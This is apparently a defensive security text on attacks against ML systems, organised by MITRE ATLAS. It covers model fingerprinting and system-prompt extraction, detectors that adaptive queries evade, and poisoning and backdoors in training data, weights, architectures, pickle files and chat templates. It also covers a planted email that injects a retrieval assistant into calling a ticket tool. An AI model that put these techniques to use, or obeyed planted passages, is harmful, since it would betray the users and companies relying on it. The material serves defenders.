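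In that demonstration, the attacker then prepared a prompt injection on their own copy of the model and used it successfully against the application. The attacker contacted the target only to ask the eight questions and carry out the attack, because all the trial and error took place on the copy. With a proprietary model, an attacker could do the same work through an ordinary account with the supplier.

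### System prompts and indexed sources

An attacker who knows which model a company uses may still not know what the company has built around it. MITRE lists the system prompt, the names of functions that the assistant can call, and the special characters that separate instructions from retrieved text as further things to look for. Some attackers get these by asking the model, others from a settings file. ATLAS has two entries for the system prompt, and rates extracting it only "feasible" but discovering it "demonstrated". The ratings differ more because of how MITRE divides its entries than because of any difference in difficulty.

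A model's description of its own instructions can be false, just as its description of its training can. If it repeats a prompt word for word in separate conversations, that is some evidence that the prompt is genuine, though a fixed decoy would also be repeated. This uncertainty doesn't reliably protect defenders, because even a rough paraphrase may be enough to show an attacker that the assistant can send mail or look up customers.

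Attackers can identify indexed sources from product documentation or from references in the assistant's answers, a technique that MITRE rates as demonstrated. If an answer cites "Claims manual, shared folder 7", an employee can check it, but an intruder can also learn which folder the assistant reads. Removing citations would do most companies more harm than good, because staff would have no easy way to catch the assistant's mistakes. It is better to show the document's title only to people with permission to open it, and to leave out server names and folder paths.

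### Why reading internal files counts as discovery

ATLAS places this reading under discovery, whose purpose MITRE describes as "post-compromise information-gathering". The intruder already has an entry point and wants to know what lies around it and what he can control from there. Reconnaissance, by contrast, helps him plan the attack. The distinction affects the defender's response. A suspicious search from outside may justify a tighter limit or a review of what the company publishes. If the same search comes from an employee's account, the defender also needs to find out who is using the account.

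The boundary between reconnaissance and discovery is less clear for models than the definition suggests. Several ATLAS techniques have "discover" in their names, including those for identifying a model's family and its classes, but an outsider can use them on a public service without compromising anything. An analyst should record whether the attacker was inside or outside the network when querying the model, because the technique's name doesn't show this.

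An intruder inside the network can find information that makes much of the work from outside unnecessary. A model registry may contain the model's parameters, so the intruder doesn't have to solve equations for them. Pipeline code shows how the company computes each feature and when it retrains the model. A settings file may give the threshold t at which the payment classifier blocks a transfer. MITRE also lists container registries, which store packaged software, and the programs running on a machine, because these show which AI tools are in use and may hold access tokens.

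Agent settings are especially useful to an intruder because they describe capabilities in plain language. They can show which data an agent reads, which tools it calls and what triggers it, such as an incoming email or a new document. Someone who learns that trigger may be able to start the agent from outside the network. The intruder may not need the settings file, since MITRE notes that asking an agent what tools it has can be enough. Attackers have also used stolen cloud account keys to check which AI models they could reach at a series of providers, and ATLAS rates this kind of search as realized.

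This kind of reconnaissance reads files without changing them, so the defender needs to know which log would show a read, as well as which would show a change, which the inventory in the previous section already covers. Cloud storage services often log changes to settings by default but not individual file reads, because reads produce so many entries. A company can turn on read logging for the model registry and the agent settings, which should have few readers, without paying to log every document that employees open.

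### Comparing the defenses by cost

The cheapest measures take away information that nobody needs. The more expensive ones try to distinguish bad uses of a service from good ones.

| Defense | Main cost | What it hinders | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unneeded scores | Little, if no other program uses them | Recovering parameters | Learning from labels |
| Access control | Managing accounts and permissions | Anonymous queries; reading of registries and settings | Use of a stolen login |
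| Rate limits | Delays for busy honest users | Attacks that need thousands of queries | Identifying a language model with eight questions |
| Decoy records | Upkeep, and some risk of confusing staff | Searching without being noticed | Avoiding or missing the decoy |
| Detecting related queries | Storage, computing and analysts' time | Repeated trials with similar inputs | Varied queries that resemble normal use |

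Removing scores should come first, but the defender has to find out who uses them. A fraud team may need the exact score to decide which payments to review. The company can keep sending scores to that team's program while the public interface returns only a decision. MITRE recommends limiting outputs, including scores, rankings and extra labels, to what the application requires.

Access control is most effective on systems that few people need to use. Perhaps a dozen employees need the model registry, and none of them needs to read it from an unknown machine. A staff assistant is harder to protect this way because everyone is supposed to use it. Requiring a login keeps outsiders out and links each question to a named user, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

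MITRE suggests combining short-term rate limits with longer quotas, and counting requests by user, key and device. A cap of 100 queries an hour would barely inconvenience most employees. At that rate, an attack that needs 50,000 queries would take almost three weeks from one account. The 21 queries against the logistic regression and LLMmap's eight would each fit within the first hour. ATLAS cautions that limits may not stop attacks that need few requests or use an offline copy, and that attackers may spread requests over several accounts.

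Defenders can also plant decoys, such as a false key in an agent's settings or an unused model in the registry, and set an alarm on each one. Ordinary work gives nobody a reason to touch a decoy, so even a single alarm deserves attention. Decoy documents in a retrieval store need more care, because the assistant may retrieve one in answer to an honest question and pass on false information. Their text should therefore concern a fictional project that no employee would ask about. Backup and indexing programs read everything, so the alarms have to exclude them.

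Hiding a language model's identity disrupts normal use far more. Pasquini and colleagues tested a filter that detected answers naming a model or vendor, or containing a typical refusal, and replaced them with either a fixed sentence or an answer from a randomly chosen other model. Both replacements cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, and the random model's answers worked better because they actively misled the tool. But when the researchers switched to other kinds of questions, they regained accuracy comparable to the original. They also reached 90% accuracy with 30 questions drawn at random from a set of everyday requests, such as rewriting sentences and summarizing paragraphs. A filter that blocked such questions would also block the assistant's normal work.

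### Detecting related queries

Queries that look harmless individually may form a suspicious pattern together. Juuti, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *PRADA*, which detects attempts to copy an image classifier. For each new query, it finds the smallest distance to the same client's earlier queries in the same class. Distances between ordinary images roughly followed a bell curve in their tests. Attackers who generate artificial images to explore the model produce a different distribution, so PRADA raises an alarm when the distances depart far enough from the bell curve. It caught every earlier copying attack the researchers tried, with no false alarms.

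Li, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2022) designed *Blacklight* to detect a different kind of search, in which an attacker changes one image little by little until the classifier gets it wrong. Blacklight reduces each image to a compact set of hashes that stays largely the same after small changes, and looks for close matches among earlier queries. It doesn't rely on account information, so an attacker can't avoid detection just by opening a new account. In tests, it detected all eight attacks, often after a handful of queries.

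Both results came from attacks designed without the detector in mind. Pal, Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2020) showed in *ActiveThief* that an attacker could copy models using queries selected from public datasets and escape PRADA, because natural images and sentences don't have the artificial spacing that PRADA looks for. Feng, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) then tested Blacklight and similar defenses in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Their attacks first tested how a detector reacted, then adjusted later queries accordingly. Success rates rose from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets, using numbers of queries that the researchers considered reasonable.

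These detectors may still be worth running, since many attackers use published tools without adapting them. But the "all eight attacks" result does not predict what a detector will catch. A buyer would learn more from how many extra queries an attacker needs once he knows about the detector, because extra queries take time and give other controls a chance to work.

False alarms limit the detectors too. Suppose a service receives 100,000 honest queries a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them:

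100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a day.

Checking 100 false alarms a day at ten minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, about a full working day for two analysts. If an attacker sends 50 queries that day and the detector catches every one, the analysts have 150 alarms to check, and two-thirds of them are false. If the attacker sends only eight, about 93% are false.

Grouping the alarms by account makes the load more manageable. If the 100,000 queries come from 5,000 employees who send 20 each, and analysts look only at accounts with three or more alarms in a day, random false alarms would flag an honest employee about twice a year across the company. In practice false alarms won't be random, because an employee who rewords the same question five times produces the kind of similar queries that a detector looks for. The defender should therefore measure the rate on real traffic before relying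 on it. The rule also gives an attacker a reason to spread queries over several accounts, and no grouping by account would expose an attacker who sends only two queries.

### A port scan and a permitted question

An attacker can use a port scan to learn which services a machine offers and often their versions. The scan tries ports that ordinary users have no reason to contact, so a firewall can record the attempts and block many of them. The defender can also make the next scan less useful by closing unneeded ports and updating the software behind the necessary ones.

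An attacker can study a model without going beyond the permitted use of the service. The questions may be ones an employee could have asked, and the model's useful answers also reveal information about it. Pasquini and colleagues observe that operating system makers could in theory standardize the small details that scanners rely on without affecting how the systems work. They doubt that anyone can do the same for language models, since hiding a model's behavior means changing it. A security team reviewing the log might find eight ordinary questions from a valid account, each with a satisfactory answer.

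## Persistence in training data and model files

An intruder who wants to stay on a conventional host usually leaves behind something that starts a program or allows a login. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of registry keys and startup folders, which make Windows run the intruder's program whenever the machine starts. A defender who finds the entry can delete it, close the account and rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

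An intruder can leave changes in four parts of an ML subsystem that those steps may not reach: the training data, the model's weights (its learned parameters θ), its architecture (the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses the weights), and the code and prompt templates packaged with the model. MITRE lists all four in ATLAS, but the evidence of real attacks is uneven. It rates poisoned training data and malware in model files as "realized", and altered weights, architectures and templates only as "demonstrated".

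### Access to machines and influence over decisions

The usual repairs end an intruder's access to machines more reliably than they end the intruder's influence over a model's decisions. The table shows how these repairs affect a change the intruder has made in each place.

| Place of the change | Restart | Password change | Rebuilt server | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Survives | Survives | Survives if the company restores the same data | Survives while the examples stay in the training set |
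| Weights | Survives, because the server reloads the file | Survives | Survives if the company reinstalls the same model file | Disappears if training starts from scratch on clean data; may survive if training continues from the old weights |
| Architecture | Survives | Survives | Survives if the company reinstalls the same model code | Survives, even from scratch |
| Packaged code or template | Survives, and runs again when the server loads or uses the model | Survives | Survives if the company reinstalls the same package | Survives if the pipeline copies it into the new package |

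Changes in the first three places normally give an attacker only influence. Packaged code can also give access, because it runs on the company's machine. A template gives influence because it changes what the model reads.

An attacker who has kept only influence over a model can regain access if the model is an agent. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built a programming agent with a backdoor that makes it send a file of credentials to an outside address when it reads a trigger comment in a code file. If a company with such an agent changes its passwords and saves the new ones in the same file, the agent will send those out the next time it is triggered. A defender who resets credentials before dealing with the model may have to reset them again.

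### A false report in a 90-day window

Suppose an intruder takes over an employee's account at the invented insurer and marks a phishing message as safe. The insurer notices the strange login and closes the account the next day. The false report stays in the database and is used in 12 or 13 weekly retrainings before it leaves the 90-day training window.

What happens afterwards depends on how the insurer trains. Let D₍ₖ₎ be the reports in the window in week k. If each model starts from scratch, a training procedure T gives

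θ₍ₖ₎ = T(D₍ₖ₎).

This calculation covers only the current window. The report's direct influence ends 90 to 97 days after it is submitted, when the first model trained without it replaces the last one trained with it. Closing the account does not bring that date forward, but deleting the report ends its direct influence at the next weekly training run. An attacker can also keep submitting false reports. At one a day, the window contains 90 of them after three months, and the number stays at 90 until the reports stop.

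Some indirect influence may last longer, because the classifier decides which messages reach employees and therefore which ones they can report. If a poisoned model lets through a new kind of phishing, reports from employees who recognize it will correct the error. But when employees take the messages for genuine, nobody reports them, and later training windows contain no examples for the classifier to learn from.

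The calculation changes if the insurer saves computing time by continuing from last week's weights:

θ₍ₖ₎ = U(θ₍ₖ₋₁₎, D₍ₖ₎),

where U is the update procedure. Last week's weights depend on last week's reports and on the weights before them, so every earlier window still contributes to the current model. The false report may fade, but no end date follows from the 90-day limit. If each update kept 95% of the remaining effect, half would be left after 13 or 14 weeks. If each kept 50%, less than 0.1% would be left after ten. Nobody can tell from the schedule which is closer to the truth, and real backdoors don't always fade steadily.

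*Curie* (2016), a paper on protecting one type of classifier from poisoning, describes both designs. It also mentions retraining whenever performance falls below a threshold, in which case the number of retrainings can't be worked out from the calendar. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026), a study of malware classifiers, describes another design. Its hypothetical company trains from scratch each time, but adds new samples to its original training set without discarding old ones. A poisoned sample then stays in every later training set unless somebody removes it. The combination of training from scratch and dropping old reports protects the insurer, and the inventory should record both rules. Restoring an archived model can still bring back the influence of a report that left the window long ago.

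### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label poisoning, unlike a false report, contains no error that a reviewer could find. In the attack that Yang and colleagues study, the attacker takes harmless programs, gives them all the same feature and uploads them to a platform where security companies collect samples. A reviewer correctly labels the programs harmless, but the classifier may learn to treat the feature as a sign of harmlessness. The attacker can then add the feature to malware.

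The attacker needs a feature that he can add without breaking the program. In one of the two datasets, only 17 of 2,381 features met that condition. For the other, a collection of Android programs, Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add any of 16,978 features, which probably makes the attack look easier than it would be. The company also runs a second model, which picks out samples unlike the training data for people to inspect. In most of the experiments, people inspected 500 samples, and the attacker's malware had to both fool the classifier and stay out of that group.

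*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai, 2020) describes a poisoning attack of this general kind that targeted only malware containing a trigger chosen by the attacker. The classifier's detection rate for that malware fell from 99.23% to as low as 0%, depending on the amount of poison. The attack was meant to leave detection of other malware intact, so a company that monitored only its overall detection rate would have had little reason to suspect it.

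The insurer's user reports have the same weakness. An outsider can send harmless messages that share an unusual feature, and employees may correctly mark them as safe.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Until recently, researchers usually described the amount of poison as a percentage, which made poisoning the largest models seem impractical because a fixed percentage of a huge dataset is a huge amount of text. The study involved researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

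They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each setting from three random starts, for a total of 72 models. An attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

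One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to work, but 250 or 500 were enough at every model size. Successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the poison enough to stop the attack.

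Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller dataset, which is closer to what a company might do itself. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

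The study tested a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is easy to measure, but most intruders would want something more useful, and more complex behavior may need more examples. The researchers trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters and did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

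The figure of 250 doesn't apply to a phishing classifier, which is a different kind of model with a different task. The finding still gives defenders a reason not to dismiss suspicious examples just because they are a tiny share of the data.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor in a supplier's language model may survive when a company fine-tunes the model on its own clean data. The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors in that study survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training that rewards answers people prefer) and adversarial training meant to remove unsafe behavior. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

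That work began with backdoors that the researchers had deliberately added after the model's initial training, using a large amount of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned whether an attacker would realistically have such access. They instead poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text for models of up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models to be helpful and harmless. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger could make the models produce gibberish, another could make them repeat their private instructions, and a third attack, which needed no trigger, made them favor certain products or false facts. The fourth, a trigger for bypassing safety training, did not persist. The gibberish attack persisted even at 0.001% of the text, about a million tokens, which is fairly close to the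 420,000 in the later study.

Zhan and colleagues tested backdoored programming agents in October 2026. They fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on clean examples of software work, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving programming tasks. They also tested versions that an attacker had strengthened before release without knowing the developer's training data. The table gives the percentage of 100 triggered cases in which the model carried out the attack.

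| Model size | Original backdoor, before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

With only 100 cases, changes of one or two percentage points mean little. The attack's success rate clearly fell sharply during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning clearly did not bring it to zero. An attack that works in 7% of cases may still be enough for an intruder who can place the trigger in many files.

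The researchers explain the drop with a short approximation. Let L(θ) be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attack. Let h be its gradient, the direction in which a change in the weights raises L fastest, and let g be the gradient of the ordinary training loss. One small step of clean training, with step size η, moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg, so that

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(g · h).

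If g and h point in roughly opposite directions, g · h is negative, so clean training raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. If they are nearly at right angles, clean training hardly affects the backdoor. Clean data almost never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't necessarily counteract the backdoor directly.

This may also explain why other studies reach different results. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Later training on clean human preference data reduced its success to almost zero. That training teaches a model to prefer harmless answers, so it directly opposes the backdoor's behavior. Training a model to fix software doesn't directly oppose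 a backdoor that sends out credentials. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attack that bypassed safety measures also disappeared during safety training, while the one that produced gibberish survived. *Sleeper Agents* fits this explanation less well, since some of its backdoors survived training against unsafe behavior.

A backdoor may remain even when the attack's success rate is near zero. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and then no more than 1% of the preference data, the attack succeeded nearly every time. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they had to poison 2% of the preference data to reach 100% success without the earlier poison. With another training method, poisoning even 5% of the preference data had little effect alone, but poisoning both datasets worked. A company that trains its assistant on employees' ratings of answers should therefore protect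 the ratings as well as the original dataset, because a small amount of poison in the ratings can reactivate a backdoor left by the original dataset.

A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning on a new task. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of persistence. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor, triggered by input length, that makes a model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor before fine-tuning, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

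Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to overwrite unknown backdoors by training in a second, known one. In 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behavior. The full method then unlearns the second backdoor, and works better than overwriting alone.

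### Backdoors in the architecture

Training from scratch discards the old weights and any backdoor stored in them, but a backdoor built into the network's architecture can survive. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a path to an image classifier that leads from the raw image straight to a late layer. A fixed calculation on this path detects a small checkerboard pattern. The calculation has no weights, so training cannot change it. When the pattern is present, the path adds a number large enough to overwhelm the signals from the rest of the network. Otherwise it adds almost nothing, and training proceeds as usual.

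On a standard test with ten classes, the altered model was right 80.2% of the time on ordinary images and 10.0% of the time when the pattern was present, no better than guessing. An unaltered model scored 81.4% and 77.8%. The researchers then reset all the weights and trained the model on a different dataset, of faces. This removed backdoors made by poisoning data or editing weights, but the architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance. The architectural backdoor also survived when they fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. In that test, the backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and the one from edited weights disappeared after one pass through the new data.

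This durability comes with less control for the attacker. He doesn't know what weights the victim's training will produce, so in these experiments he could cause errors but not choose which wrong answer the model gave. A phishing classifier with such a backdoor might label every triggered message safe after one training run and phishing after the next. The model can also learn during training to cancel the added signal if ordinary inputs set it off too often. The experiments used a type of image classifier that was already old in 2022. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports other cases in which backdoors in a model's structure survived full retraining, but notes that no widely used benchmark labels such structures in detail. Tools that claim to remove them are therefore hard to judge.

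Simple models have an equivalent weakness in the code around them. MITRE's entry on altered architectures includes operations added before or after the model. If an intruder edits the insurer's pipeline so that one group of senders always gets a favorable reputation value, each new classifier will receive the same misleading input, even if nobody has tampered with the user reports. The change is visible in the code history, which the insurer keeps for a year, so it is much easier to find than a poisoned weight.

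### Code and templates in model files

Many model files contain more than weights. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call functions chosen by the person who made the file. Loading the file therefore runs code with the permissions of the program that loads it. MITRE warns that a model with embedded malware may continue to work as expected.

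If the insurer's models are pickle files, an intruder who uploads one to the registry can run code on the mail filter's server each time it loads the file, including after a restart. The code could open a new connection to the intruder even after the insurer has changed all its passwords. This is continued access in the ordinary sense. Endpoint monitoring may detect the unexpected process or connection.

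A language model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that turns the system prompt and the conversation into the single text the model reads. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied templates in GGUF files, which combine a model's weights, settings and template. Without changing the weights, they added fewer than ten lines to the template that inserted a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. Across 18 models, the trigger reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, or made the models include an attacker's web address in more than 80% of cases. They measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent.

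The altered template runs on every request, including after the server reloads the file. Fine-tuning the weights does not remove it unless the pipeline supplies a new template. MITRE added this technique to ATLAS on 31 July 2026 as Modify Prompt Construction Logic.

Companies can easily receive a template from someone other than the model's developer, because developers usually publish full-size weights and volunteers make the compressed GGUF files that most people run. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but only 3,130 distinct templates. Most files must therefore share a template with many others, which makes it practical for a company to compare a downloaded template with the developer's original and have a person read any differences. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered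 files.

### What safer formats and signatures establish

Safetensors, a format that stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, cannot, unlike pickle, hold instructions that run when the file is loaded. Replacing pickle with safetensors removes one way for an attacker to reach the server, and usually requires only a conversion and some testing. A company should convert an untrusted pickle file on an isolated machine, because converting the file requires loading it.

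Safetensors is a safer format, but it loads poisoned weights as readily as clean ones. The architecture still comes from separate model code, and *BadTemplate* (2026) points out that the chat template is normally distributed with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A company can therefore store its weights in safetensors and still load an altered template from a file stored alongside them.

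Running templates in a sandbox, an environment with few permissions, has a similar limit. In 2024, a flaw in a popular library, llama-cpp-python, allowed a template to run commands on the host because the library did not sandbox it. Sandboxing fixes that flaw but doesn't stop a template from inserting text into the prompt, which templates are designed to do.

A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, provided the company already trusts the publisher's public key. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs it with the matching private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

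A valid signature doesn't show that the training data was clean. A supplier may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages before signing it, and a dishonest supplier can sign a model it knows is backdoored. If the insurer's pipeline signs each new classifier automatically, the classifier trained on the intruder's false report will have a valid signature. An old model that the insurer withdrew because of a fault will also have one, so the mail filter should check that the version is approved as well as checking the signature.

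The signature also has to cover the whole package. If it covers only the weights, an intruder can replace the template and the check will still succeed. Fogel and colleagues note that ordinary software has standards for tracing a program cryptographically from its source to its release, and that open models have nothing equivalent for templates. A company can partly fill this gap internally by signing a record that lists the hashes of the weights, model code, tokenizer, template and training dataset together. That record won't prove the dataset clean either, but if the insurer later finds a poisoned report, it can use the record to identify the models trained on that report.

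### Reviewing what enters the training set

Signatures protect a model after training, so the insurer needs other checks on the reports that go in. Suppose employees file 400 reports a day, or 2,800 a week, and a reviewer reads a random 5% of them before each retraining. At two minutes each, the 140 reports take a little under five hours. The chance of picking at least one of m false reports is about

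1 − 0.95ᵐ.

If an attacker files one false report a day, a reviewer has about a 30% chance of picking at least one of them in a given week. Over 13 weeks, or 91 reports, the chance rises to 99%. But the reviewer must also recognize the report as false, and a single "safe" label on a well-written phishing message can look like an honest mistake.

Time is better spent reading the reports that conflict most with the current model's scores, such as messages marked safe that the classifier scored as almost certain phishing. These are likely to include both false reports and the most valuable honest corrections, so the insurer shouldn't discard them automatically. It can also limit how much one employee contributes and count identical messages once, since an outsider who sends a single message to 500 employees might cause hundreds of reports.

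Holding new reports for two weeks before using them would give investigators time to find a stolen account. It would also leave the classifier two weeks behind the latest phishing, which is a serious drawback for a mail filter. The insurer could hold only the reports that mark a message as safe, because those could train the classifier to let the attacker's later mail through. These measures don't reliably stop clean-label poisoning, because the reviewer would agree with the labels.

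### Separated duties and checks before release

An intruder with one data scientist's password could change the insurer's pipeline code, train a model and put it into service without anyone else taking part.

To separate these duties, a second person approves changes to the code, and the pipeline can write only to a test area. A different account, which the data scientists don't control, checks each model, signs it and moves it to the registry. The mail filter accepts only models with that signature. Weekly human approval would soon become a formality, so routine retrainings can go through automatically if they pass the checks, but a person must approve any change to the pipeline, architecture or template. These controls don't stop the false report, because it comes through a button that every employee is supposed to use.

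The checks before release should differ by component. The architecture, template and feature code should stay the same from week to week, so the releasing account can compare them exactly with the last approved version, and any mismatch needs an explanation. The weights change with every retraining, so exact comparison is useless for them and the insurer has to compare behavior instead.

The insurer can start by testing each new classifier on a fixed set of messages that user reports cannot alter. It can also run yesterday's 200,000 messages through both the old and the new classifier. If they disagree on 0.1%, an analyst has 200 messages to read, which takes about three hours at a minute each. Comparing only with last week's model would miss slow poisoning, because 13 weekly changes of 0.1% could add up to 1.3%, or 2,600 messages a day. The insurer should therefore also compare the new classifier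 with an older approved one, though some of the differences will come from legitimate learning.

Such tests miss triggers that don't occur in the test messages. Zhan and colleagues' agents never carried out the attack in the 100 matching cases without the trigger. Searching for an unknown trigger is a separate and harder task. Ordinary tests can still reveal careless tampering. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. A company that knew the original's score would have had good reason to reject the file. The same test would not have helped with the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 0% to 4.3% after the researchers inserted the backdoor.

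## Persistence in document stores, agent memory and tool settings

The insurer checks each new classifier before release, but its assistant's answers can change without a release because the software around the model supplies fresh text with every question. An attacker who can write to the assistant's documents, memory, settings or tools can influence later answers without changing the training data or the model file.

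### From a customer's email to a support ticket

Suppose an outsider emails the insurer's claims mailbox on 2 March. The message looks like a claim for storm damage, but in one paragraph the sender describes a false procedure for such claims and asks for a support ticket. That night the indexing program adds the message to the retrieval store. For seven weeks nobody asks about storm damage, so the planted passage has no effect.

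On 20 April a claims handler asks the assistant how to process a storm claim. The search software picks ten passages, including the planted one, and passes them to the model with her question. The model may repeat the false procedure in its answer. It may also follow the planted request and call the ticket tool, and the ticket system accepts the call because it comes from the assistant's service account.

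After 2 March, the insurer's own programs carry out every step of the attack, so the attacker needs no running process or open connection. He also needs no permissions inside the network, because the assistant uses those of the claims handler and the service account. MITRE lists this route in ATLAS as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, and notes that the planted text may persist for a long time and affect several users and AI tools. Text can also reach a store through service desks, shared document systems and scanned invoices, just as it can through email.

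### How a scheduled task differs

On a conventional host, a scheduled task runs a program at a set time, and a startup entry runs one when the machine starts. The operating system keeps both in known places, so a defender can list them and compare them with a trusted baseline. Endpoint monitoring can also record the program when it runs.

A colleague's question triggers the planted email, which names no program and has no schedule. The only process that runs is the assistant. The defender can list the store's 400,000 documents, but the list doesn't show which of them contains a false procedure.

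A planted passage is less reliable for the attacker than a scheduled task, which runs at its set time. The passage does nothing until somebody asks the assistant a suitable question, and may do nothing even then. The attacker also can't tell whether the passage worked unless the assistant has a tool that sends information out.

The difference is smaller if an agent starts automatically, for instance whenever an email arrives, because the attacker can then decide when it runs by timing the email.

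### How a passage gets retrieved

The search software compares meanings by means of embeddings. An embedding is a row of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar rows. A common measure of the similarity between a question q and a passage p is the cosine of the angle between their rows:

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

where q · p is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the two rows.

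This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. Suppose the claims handler's question is at (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A page of the claims manual at (0.96, 0.28) has similarity 0.80, and a travel policy at (1, 0) has 0.60. If the planted passage is at (0.8, 0.6), its similarity is 0.96 and it ranks first.

Adding another 100,000 travel policies would not change that order, because only documents closer to the question than the planted passage can lower its rank. The large size of the store therefore protects the insurer much less than one might expect.

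Being retrieved is only half of what the attacker needs, since the passage must also change what the model does. Let r be the probability that the software retrieves the passage for a relevant question, and c the probability that the passage changes the output once the model has read it. With invented values of 0.3 and 0.5, the joint probability is

r × c = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15,

or 15% for each relevant question. If ten such questions were independent, the chance of at least one changed output would be

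1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The ten outcomes are probably not independent, because the passage, the store and the model stay much the same from one question to the next. If the questions are so alike that the software retrieves the passage for all of them or for none, the chance of at least one changed output is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 30%. If the model also reacts the same way every time, the chance falls to 15%, but any change then affects all ten outputs. The expected number of changed outputs is 1.5 in all three cases, so it is a safer figure for planning than the 80%, which assumes independence.

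### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested both conditions on stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. For each store, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and picked a false answer to each. They then planted five passages per question, and the software retrieved five passages to answer it. The attacker could add passages but could not read the store or query the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the assistant gave the chosen false answer 97%, 99% and 91% of the time, respectively.

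The researchers also planted texts that met only one condition. The results for the smallest store are the clearest.

| Planted text | Planted passages among the five retrieved | False answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the question, contains no false answer | 100% | 3% |
| Tuned to steer the model, does not resemble the question | 0% | 2% |
| Supports the false answer, with nothing added to aid retrieval | 48% | 69% |
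| Written to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The third row should worry a company most, because these texts simply contain wrong information. They succeeded every time in the 5.2-million-passage store. An outdated manual could mislead the assistant just as well, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find none in the manual or the attack text.

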